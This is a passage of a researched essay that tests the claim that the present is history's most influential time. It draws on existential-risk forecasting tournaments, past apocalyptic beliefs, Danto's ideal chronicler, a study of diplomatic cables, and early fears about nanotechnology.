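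Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and could revise them. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written explanations. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, they also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

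| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) points out that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but experts rated the chance of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did for AI and about seven times as high for nuclear war. The nuclear comparison is less certain because only about ten nuclear experts took part. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. In Luisa Rodriguez and Keiran Harris's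 podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, suggested that the groups may differ in how fragile they think the world is. If so, much of their disagreement does not depend on knowing more about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument changed few participants' minds. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would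 be.

The first pattern can also be explained without bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 should make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second pattern is better evidence of a bias, because these participants were wrong about something the organisers could check. But they were wrong about other people's opinions, and they could still be right about the technology.

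The lack of movement doesn't show whose estimates are biased. Each group heard the other's arguments, but the superforecasters stayed near 1 per cent and the experts near 6. If both groups were looking for confirmation, the experts' estimates may be too high, the superforecasters' too low, or both. One would expect the same result if either group had been right from the start and had recognised that the other's arguments were weak.

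Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast, then often waiting more than a week for anyone to respond. By then he had forgotten most of what he had read. His team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted he had ever done so in a comment thread. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

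The figures on who took part suggest that selection contributed to the gap. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider extinction risk a priority. The institute warned that the experts who signed up might not represent their fields. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were probably more open than their colleagues to unusual ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon die out. That is plausible. The attendance figures, however, can't separate the effects of the movement's arguments, its social life and any greater knowledge its members have of the subject.

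Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction, which counts against the higher estimates. Among experts on AI, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent overall, but 0.24 per cent for the fifth who predicted others best, a group of only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may just mean that they knew one another's views. Hadshar and the institute note some evidence linking this skill to accuracy about the near future, but the link may not hold for forecasts about 2100.

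Even the size of the gap is uncertain. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the wording, but the tournament did not test this. Both groups answered the same questions, so wording alone would not explain their disagreement unless it affected one group more than the other. Still, the effect of wording means that neither the 1 per cent nor the 6 per cent estimate is a measurement in the ordinary sense.

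### A first check on accuracy

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Individual superforecasters and experts were less accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

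Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts, which is evidence that specialists do not always exaggerate. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts had given 24.6 per cent. For the Olympiad alone, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent.

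But experts also expected faster progress in green technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. So the experts' better forecasts about AI may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change that happened to be right in that field.

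None of this settles who was right about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Someone could predict AI's mathematical ability perfectly and still be wrong about whether AI would kill anyone. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

### Critics of the field and their motives

Some critics think the make-up of the field affects its conclusions. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, argued that one approach dominates the field and rests on values that most people do not share. They wanted a wider range of people and methods. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that prominent estimates of existential risk are higher than the evidence supports.

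Cremer and Kemp's criticism gives a reason to expect shared errors, but it does not show which estimates are wrong or by how much. Thorstad goes through the arguments for each risk, which is slower but could show that a particular estimate is too high even if nobody in the field were biased. MacAskill similarly writes in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that he does not like using biases to dismiss an argument outright. He thinks they should make people cautious about moving far from their prior.

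Defenders of the field can point out that people outside it have motives too. A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to play down dangers that might lead to regulation, and sometimes a reason to play them up, since a product that could threaten humanity must be very capable. A critic can build a career on criticism, and superforecasters have an interest in protecting their reputations, which rest partly on not being carried away by dramatic predictions. A motive may not discredit an argument at all, but anyone who discounts researchers' estimates because of their motives should also discount reassurances from people who have motives of their own.

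Researchers in the field also do not all benefit from high estimates of the same risks. Someone who wants money for work on engineered diseases gains if donors think those diseases are likely to cause extinction, but loses if donors think AI is the greater threat. The motive to persuade should therefore vary between researchers, and critics could test for it by checking whether each group's estimates are highest for the risk it works on. In the tournament, estimates for different risks rose and fell together, which suggests that this rivalry is not the main influence on them.

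### Reducing confirmation bias

Wanting to be fair does not seem to be enough. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the capital-punishment experiment and found that telling people to be objective and unbiased made little difference. Bias fell much more in another group, who were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

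Researchers can test arguments about the present in the same way. Someone who accepts a six-step argument that AI will cause extinction could ask whether they would accept a six-step argument, with equally uncertain steps, that it won't. They could also imagine that someone in another century had made the argument about that century. If it would not have persuaded them then, they need to identify what makes the present different. The technique can't make up for missing evidence, and it may not help people much if they have never heard a good version of the opposing argument.

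Averaging a group's forecasts reduces independent mistakes but not shared ones. In the tournament, median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but both experts and superforecasters still underestimated AI.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as scientists with opposing views jointly designing decisive tests. The partners may still disagree at the end. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried it, found that about 34 per cent reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These are self-reports, and people may be reluctant to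 admit that they have changed their minds, or that they have not.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants, so the selection effect was present here too. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Unlike the tournament's participants, they could talk on video calls. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

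At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried, but the discussion may not have caused this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

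Nobody can decisively test a forecast about 2100, so the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups on average. Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their peers would have changed their minds by 2030. The institute thought this was mostly because people expect trusted colleagues to have good reasons for changing their minds, but it could also mean that both groups follow their friends.

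The project did more to identify where the groups disagreed than to reduce the disagreement. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Yet both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

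They disagreed much more about when this might happen, which matters most for the hinge claim. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, within the lifetimes of most people now alive, while the sceptics' was 2450.

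## Past judgements that an age was decisive

MacAskill's third reason for suspecting bias is that people have often misjudged the importance of events in their own time. He lists no examples in his chapter, and says only that people lack a good record of such predictions and have "some track record of being badly wrong". This claim combines two questions: how often people have thought their own time decisive, and how often they were right. The answers can differ, because hardly any generation could be right that it mattered most, even if every generation were right that much depended on it.

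### How often people have thought so

Li Si made the speech that MacAskill quotes when Qin was the strongest of seven rival Chinese states. He wanted its young king to destroy the other six at once. If the king waited, he said, the feudal lords would recover and form an alliance, and then not even a ruler with the virtues of the Yellow Emperor, a legendary sage-king, could annex their lands. Two thousand years later, in the 1780s, the future US president John Adams wrote that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". He thought it vital that they should begin well, because institutions that began badly would never return to the right path except by accident. MacAskill quotes this in a footnote to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*

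Both men were trying to persuade someone. An adviser urging a king to go to war has reason to call the moment decisive whether or not he believes it, so the speech is poor evidence of what Li Si believed, and poorer evidence that salience made him believe it. The historian Sima Qian, who recorded the speech more than a century later, knew that Qin had won, and some of the grand language may be his. People have little reason to preserve the speech of a minister who promised the chance of 10,000 ages to a king who then lost. They also don't collect quotations from those who thought they lived in ordinary times, so two striking remarks are weak evidence of how common the belief was.

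MacAskill's post also gives a longer list of times that would have seemed momentous to the people living in them, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. He says these people might have had good evidence of being at the hinge of history "had they thought about it", so he is guessing what they would have concluded. Most of them probably never considered the question.

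Religious movements provide better evidence, because believers sometimes named a date and acted on it. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, read in the Book of Daniel that 2,300 days would pass before the cleansing of a sanctuary. He took each day to mean a year and the cleansing to mean Christ's return. Counting from 457 BC, he expected the return between March 1843 and March 1844. When nothing happened, his followers settled on 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands waited for that day, and some left their crops in the fields. Afterwards many gave up the belief. Others decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group.

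The Millerites' failed prophecy was not a prediction of human extinction. People who believe in the Last Judgement expect history to end as God intended, with the righteous saved, whereas extinction would leave nobody to save. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces serious thought about human extinction to the Enlightenment, and naturalists began to accept only around 1800 that any species had died out. The many earlier prophecies of the end are therefore not failed extinction forecasts. They are closer to the hinge claim in how believers saw their own role. The Millerites could not change the date, but they thought they could still help other people to save their souls, and that this was worth more than anything else they could do with the time left.

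After 1945, nuclear weapons gave people a secular reason to expect the end of civilisation. In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless governments restrained the nuclear arms race.

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisits a forecast about overpopulation that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published in 1960. Their formula makes the world's population roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until November 13, 2026. This gives about 2.7 billion for 1960, not far below the true figure of 3 billion, then 18 billion when ten years are left and infinity on the day itself. The day is a Friday the 13th and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, so he probably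 did not mean the date entirely seriously. He was serious that growth could not continue as it had for centuries, and it did not. The growth rate began to fall around 1970, and the population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

In April 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether "we are living in the end times", and 39 per cent said yes. The share was 76 per cent among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 63 per cent among evangelical Protestants and 23 per cent among people with no religion. Only 10 per cent of all respondents thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime. Some Christians use "the end times" for the whole period since the first century, so a respondent could say yes without thinking that the 2020s are special.

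Other pollsters have asked whether people expect the world to end in their own lifetimes. Christianity Today reported a December 2012 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute in which 15 per cent of Americans expected to live to see the end of the world described in the Book of Revelation. *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World is Coming* (Ipsos, 2012) reports that in March of that year 14 per cent of 16,262 adults in 21 countries agreed that the world would end while they were alive. The figure was 22 per cent in the United States and Turkey but only 6 per cent in France. One in ten respondents, and one in five in China, agreed that the Mayan calendar, which some people said ended in 2012, marked the end of the world.

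The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues asked a similar question for *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), whose main study had 1,409 American participants. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime*, reports that 28.9 per cent expected the world to end in their lifetime. This is higher than the American figure for 2012, but it doesn't show that the belief has spread, because the samples differed. Ipsos used an online panel and left out people over 64, while Billet's team drew its participants from five religious groups and the nonreligious, so the total depends partly on how many of each took part. Felton adds that the belief generally became less common with age, though not among evangelical Protestants. This could be because a student expects to live 60 more years and a pensioner perhaps 15.

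Participants also meant different things by the end of the world. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that some people mean extinction, some the destruction of the planet, and others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia. Participants who thought the end was near and caused by humans were more willing to support extreme action against global risks, according to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary of the study published by Billet's former department, UBC Psychology. Those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less willing to support prevention.

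The people whose views are closest to the hinge claim expect a disaster soon, think humans will cause it and believe they can do something about it. The overall percentages also include many who accept only one or two of these ideas. Even so, most respondents in the Pew, Ipsos and Billet surveys rejected the basic statement, so it is an exaggeration to say that everybody always thinks the end is near. A large minority does, at least in the United States. None of these pollsters asked people to compare their generation's influence with that of any other.

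### Li Si and Adams in hindsight

Li Si is an example of bias only if he was mistaken, and he may not have been. The king took his advice, conquered the last of the six states in 221 BC and became the first emperor of China. His dynasty fell within 15 years, but the Han emperors who followed kept much of its system of government, and China had emperors until 1912. Nobody can check Li Si's claim that the chance would not come again, because the king took the chance. The phrase "10,000 ages" was a figure of speech meaning a very long time, and by any ordinary standard the king's decision was among the most consequential in Chinese history.

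It is too early to judge Adams's claim that American institutions would last for thousands of years, since they are not yet 250 years old. The evidence for his other claim, that institutions that begin badly can be corrected only by accident, is mixed. The Constitution of 1787 protected slavery, and Americans later abolished it deliberately, though only after a civil war. But every state still has two senators regardless of its population, and the Constitution forbids amendments that deprive a state of its equal vote without its consent. People who consider that arrangement a mistake could reasonably cite Adams.

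MacAskill's footnote presents Adams and the other American founders as a possible exception to the rule that people at influential times did not know it. His candidates for the most influential times in history include the formation of the United States, the colonial period, the founding of the world religions and the Second World War. The last three also appear in his list of times that might have misled the people living through them. The two lists are consistent, because at most one of these times can have been the most influential ever. But if these times are candidates for the most influential, they can't also be evidence that people were wrong to think a great deal depended on them.

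Neither Li Si nor Adams seems to have compared his generation with everyone who would ever live, which is the comparison that would make him wrong. Adams was comparing his generation with later Americans who would live under its institutions. A person can be right that a decision will shape one country for centuries and have no opinion about whether people in the year 5000 will face a more important one. People who make the hinge claim today do have an opinion about this, so the successes and failures of earlier statesmen are only a rough guide to whether that claim is right.

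### Danto's ideal chronicler

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that nobody can know the historical significance of an event when it happens. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything about the past and present and can analyse all of it without limit. Even this chronicler could not say how later historians would judge today's events, because their judgements will depend on things that have not happened yet. In 1618, for example, nobody could have written that the Thirty Years War had just begun.

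In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) illustrate the argument with the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789. To anticipate its significance, the chronicler would have had to predict the whole course of the French Revolution, and then how it would change ideas about who has the right to rule. They also mention the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as apparent counterexamples, since people immediately recognised both as historic and still do.

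Influentialness in MacAskill's sense does not depend on what happens afterwards, so Danto's argument does not directly refute the hinge claim. But to estimate the expected good they can do in the distant future, people have to predict the kind of consequences that Danto thought unpredictable. The less they can foresee, the less they can know about their own influence.

Danto's argument is also weaker for some events than for others. Historians keep revising the significance of the storming of the Bastille because later events keep affecting how it looks. If everyone died next year, no later event could make that a minor episode. Value lock-in, if complete, would also leave little for later events to change. People who expect either can therefore accept his argument about ordinary events, but they still have to show that what they expect is likely.

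### Two million diplomatic cables

An ideal test would have experts rate every event as it happened and other experts rate the same events decades later. Nobody has such ratings, so Risi and colleagues used 1,952,029 cables, the messages sent between the US State Department and its embassies, from 1973 to 1979. Many were about travel schedules and embassy parties. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09 per cent, for its official documentary history of American foreign policy, and Risi and colleagues counted these as historically important.

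The researchers scored how important each cable seemed at the time it was written, using 22 pieces of information attached to it. A cable gained points if, for instance, it was secret or its sender had marked it for the president or secretary of state. It lost points if it was labelled routine. Two historians read hundreds of cables before the team set the number of points for each item.

The score worked well when the task was easy. The researchers measured its success on a scale where 1 means picking out all the chosen cables and no others. It achieved 0.86 when there were equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, but only 0.05 when all the unchosen cables were included, more than 1,100 for each chosen one. It was still as good at recognising an important cable, but there were now so many unimportant ones that wrongly picking even a small proportion of them produced far more mistakes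 than successes.

The researchers also give detailed results for 1979, the year they used to compare the score with a computer model.

| Cables from 1979 | Original importance score | Computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked, and later chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Picked, but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Not picked, but chosen | 151 | 141 |
| Neither picked nor chosen | 320,733 | 321,313 |

The historians chose only 2.2 per cent of the 770 cables that the score picked out, but a cable taken at random from 1979 had about a 0.05 per cent chance of being chosen, so cables with high scores were some 40 times as likely to be important. The score wrongly picked only about one in 430 of the unimportant cables. Most of its picks were still wrong because important cables were so rare.

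The computer model was a stand-in for Danto's chronicler. The researchers trained it on cables from 1973 to 1978, along with the historians' choices, and then asked it to predict the choices for 1979. It could use the text of the cables, sorted into 500 topics, and their metadata. The historians had chosen 27 (13.5 per cent) of the 200 cables it picked. The researchers read the other 173 and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as the correct picks, such as the negotiations over Namibian independence. The historians had perhaps chosen one cable from several about the same event, so the model may have recognised important events better than the table suggests.

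The model failed partly because values later changed. One of the chosen cables it scored lowest came from a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. This was an administrative matter in the 1970s, and it became historically important because later generations came to care about gay rights. The model could not have learned this from the other cables, because no other chosen cable from those years was like it.

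Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct" and that the score badly overstated the importance of contemporary events. The second conclusion depends heavily on the cut-off they set, which was the one that gave the best overall result. A stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false positives but missed more of the chosen cables. Diplomats who marked a cable secret and urgent meant that few people should see it and that they should see it immediately. They were not predicting what historians would think, and they never said that 770 cables from 1979 would be historic. Nearly all of the 25 highest-scoring false positives were secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The researchers acknowledge that the score is an imperfect measure of what people thought at the time.

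The model was also not an exact test of Danto's argument. It had much less information than his chronicler, who would know everything that had happened in the world, not just what was in the cables. But it was also trained on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978, which nobody in 1979 could have known because the historians made them decades later. A better model might do better, but it would be hard to say how much of the improvement came from modelling events more accurately and how much from modelling the historians' preferences.

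Perhaps the most relevant finding for the hinge claim is that, of the ten highest-scoring cables in the collection, eight were about the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. People may be able to recognise a few enormous events as they happen, and still be unable to tell which of a thousand smaller ones will matter. Defenders of the hinge claim can say that the arrival of superhuman AI would be such an enormous event. But the study can't show how well people compare their own decade with others, because every cable came from the same seven years.

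### Dangers overrated and underrated

The 2019 post gives six examples of technological dangers that people overrated: nuclear power, manure from horse-drawn carts, genetically modified crops, bicycles, trains and many modern drugs. Some of these fears are hard to defend, such as the warning by some doctors in the 1890s that cycling could leave women with a permanently strained expression called "bicycle face". There is also little support for fears about eating approved genetically modified crops. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even counting the Chernobyl disaster, but this is partly because people who feared it insisted on strict rules.

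The other examples are less clear. According to a popular story, *The Times* predicted in 1894 that nine feet of manure would cover London's streets within 50 years, but nobody seems able to find the article. The manure did attract flies and spread disease, and the problem disappeared because cars replaced horses. Trains were dangerous, though they did not suffocate their passengers as some people had feared. On the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, a locomotive ran over the politician William Huskisson, who died that night. A German company began selling thalidomide as a safe sedative in 1957, and the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies before the company withdrew it four years later.

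Anyone can make an equally long list of dangers that people underrated. Several workers died making the lead additive for petrol in 1924, and public-health scientists warned about the exhaust fumes, but an official committee found no good reason to ban leaded petrol. Drivers in some countries could still buy it in the 21st century. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust in factories in 1931 but did not ban asbestos completely until 1999.

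Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the most troubling example. Engineers introduced them around 1930 because they were safer than the poisonous or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. For more than 40 years, almost nobody thought them dangerous. Then, in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

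Opinion about lead and asbestos was also divided. Some experts gave early warnings, and companies and governments ignored them. Whether a society overrated or underrated a danger can therefore depend on whether one looks at the views of its doctors, its newspapers or its ministers. For the hinge claim, the most relevant views would be those of specialists who had studied the danger for years, and few of the people who feared bicycles or trains were such specialists.

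The closest thing to the investigation MacAskill asked for is a 2013 study by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner for the European Environment Agency. They looked at 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms, and judged that in only four had regulators acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. One of the four was the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. In most of the other 84, the danger was real or still uncertain, or regulators had never acted on the alarm.

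This suggests that people are too quick to describe warnings as false alarms, but it doesn't show what proportion of warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner began with a list of supposed false alarms instead of a random sample of warnings. They also counted an alarm only if regulators had acted on it, so a scare such as bicycle face, which led to no regulation, would not qualify. To find the proportion, someone would have to collect all the warnings from years chosen in advance and follow each one up.

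Even a complete count would be weak evidence of whether people think their own time is decisive. Someone who feared bicycles in the 1890s thought they would harm cyclists, not that the decade would determine humanity's future. A person could overrate every new machine without overrating the importance of the century, and the reverse is also possible.

### Why warnings are hard to score

A forecast that an event has a 20 per cent chance is not wrong just because the event does not happen. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy had put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. There was no war, but even by Kennedy's estimate peace was at least as likely as war. Suppose a pessimist gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster and an optimist gives 1 per cent. The pessimist therefore gives an 80 per cent chance of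 no disaster, and the optimist 99 per cent. If no disaster happens, the Bayes factor in the optimist's favour is only about 1.24, which is weak evidence that the optimist's estimate was better.

Repeated forecasts are more informative than a single one. If someone makes ten independent forecasts of 20 per cent and all the probabilities are correct, there is about an 11 per cent chance that none of the events happens. With 20 forecasts, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A long period without an event is also evidence against high estimates of its risk. Both superpowers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. At a 5 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 2 per cent; at 1 per cent, it would have been 46 per cent. The record therefore counts strongly against the view that nuclear war was almost inevitable, but only slightly against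 the view that it was a serious possibility.

A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, after Molina and Rowland's warning and the 1985 discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. A team led by NASA scientists later estimated that without such limits, about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. If the limits had come early enough to prevent any visible damage, the original warning might now be remembered as a false alarm. The UBC Psychology summary fits this pattern, since people who expected a disaster caused by humans were also more willing to pay to prevent it.

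But anyone whose prediction has failed can say that the warning worked, much as some Millerites said that the event had taken place in heaven. Such a claim needs independent evidence, which the chemistry provides for CFCs but which is weaker for C. P. Snow's prediction. Snow had made his prediction conditional on the arms race continuing, and in 1963 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests. But more countries acquired the bomb and stockpiles kept growing until the 1980s, so his condition was largely met, yet the explosion he had called certain did not come within ten years.

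Comparing places that took a warning seriously with places that didn't can sometimes help show whether the warning was exaggerated. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that many computers would fail because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Some countries spent heavily on repairs, while Italy and several others did much less. Little went wrong in either group, which suggests that at least part of the alarm was excessive. Nobody can make this comparison for a threat to all of humanity, because everyone would share the same outcome whether or not they took the warning seriously.

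A selection effect also distorts the record of extinction predictions, because no one survives to record a correct one. Imagine a thousand planets whose inhabitants correctly estimate that they have a 20 per cent chance of dying out in the next century. Everyone dies on about 200 of them, and historians on the other 800 record that the prediction did not come true. Historians on another thousand planets, where the danger was imaginary, record the same thing. A list of failed predictions therefore can't by itself show whether the danger was real.

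This excuses a failed prophecy only if its fulfilment would have left nobody to record it, and most of the failures in this history were not of that kind. A nuclear war in the 1960s would probably have left survivors, and so would mass starvation from overpopulation. People might also survive value lock-in, though whoever controlled the future might control the history books as well. Even warnings of extinction often depend on earlier steps that people would survive and could check, such as the invention of a particular machine by a certain date. Writers on nanotechnology have been predicting some of these steps since 1986.

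## Expectations about nanotechnology since 1986

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed making things by placing individual molecules precisely. Assemblers, programmable machines smaller than a living cell, would do the work. Drexler expected them to cure diseases and make almost any product cheaply, but he also warned that they could destroy life on Earth. Over the next two decades, several writers on human extinction ranked this technology among the greatest dangers of the coming century. Nobody has built an assembler, and researchers who study extinction now worry much more about AI and engineered diseases.

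People can have good reasons to fear something that then fails to happen, and some forecasts about nanotechnology run to 2100, so it is too early to judge them. Although the fears may look like a clear case of people overrating the dangers of their own time, diagnosing a bias requires examining what people expected, when they expected it and why they changed their minds.

### How an assembler would copy itself

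*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes at length Drexler's description of a basic assembler, a box of about a million atoms with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, and a device reads instructions from a tape. The arm presses each molecule against the unfinished product, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Drexler thought the arm could do this a million times a second. Some enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, process molecules at nearly that rate, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could move back and forth fifty million times as fast.

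To copy itself, an assembler would also need energy, chemicals, a tape reader and probably a small computer. The tape would hold instructions for building all of these parts and another tape. Drexler estimated that the whole system would have fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

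One such machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy would also copy itself, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in the same ten hours. If each machine contained a billion carbon atoms, it would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and all 69 billion would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Thirty more doublings would take a little over eight hours and bring the total to about 1.5 tonnes. After 138 doublings, 38 hours from the start, the machines would outweigh the Earth.

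This alarmed people because almost all the growth comes at the end. Anyone who waited for visible evidence of a problem would have only hours to solve it. But nothing keeps doubling for long. Drexler's imaginary replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, which would soon run out. Bacteria can double about as fast, but their numbers stay limited because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The calculation assumes unlimited materials and energy, so whether replicators would be dangerous depends on whether they could find both outdoors.

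In the "grey goo" scenario, Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that spread like pollen, out-compete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The goo need not be grey or gooey, as the name was meant to suggest that machines able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a species of crabgrass. In a letter added to the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) says his original book explained that sensibly designed replicators would depend on specially prepared materials, and so would be harmless if they escaped.

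### Two fields with one name

Most of what people now call nanotechnology is the science of materials and devices measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, such as fine particles, thin coatings and very small transistors. It does not involve assemblers, and its products do not copy themselves. Drexler says that researchers already studying these materials and devices found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. The United States began spending billions of dollars on the field through its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, but he says the organisers treated molecular manufacturing, his original idea, as taboo.

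Drexler is not a neutral source, but others had also noticed the split. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described him as a prophet to his followers and asked whether the rapidly developing science would leave him behind.

The shared name makes it easy to misjudge old predictions. Someone may say that nanotechnology arrived on time because they are thinking of computer chips, or that it never came because they are thinking of assemblers. Leaders of the newer field predicted a trillion-dollar market within ten years. Whether they were right depends largely on whether that market includes the full price of every phone that contains a nanoscale chip.

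### The warnings from 1992 to 2008

In June 1992 Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who wanted to know when to expect nanotechnology. Drexler disliked the question but said that "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications", according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*. Some scientists already thought the idea was science fiction. They objected that nobody could build a machine out of molecules, because molecules never stay still. Supporters replied that researchers at IBM had recently arranged 35 xenon atoms on a surface to spell the company's name.

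Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the dangers to a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics differed from earlier threats because their products could copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organisation, whereas an individual or small group might need only knowledge to cause a disaster with these technologies. He considered the breakthrough needed for assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". He also quoted Sagan's passage on the time of perils, and wrote that he was only now realising how deep Sagan's insight was.

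Two years later Bostrom listed the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. He put nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to design than a defence against it, and because governments would find the technology hard to control. He also thought it might start an arms race in which each side gained by striking first. He offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. The list covered only sudden extinction, and elsewhere the paper described how superintelligence might leave humanity alive but without most of its potential.

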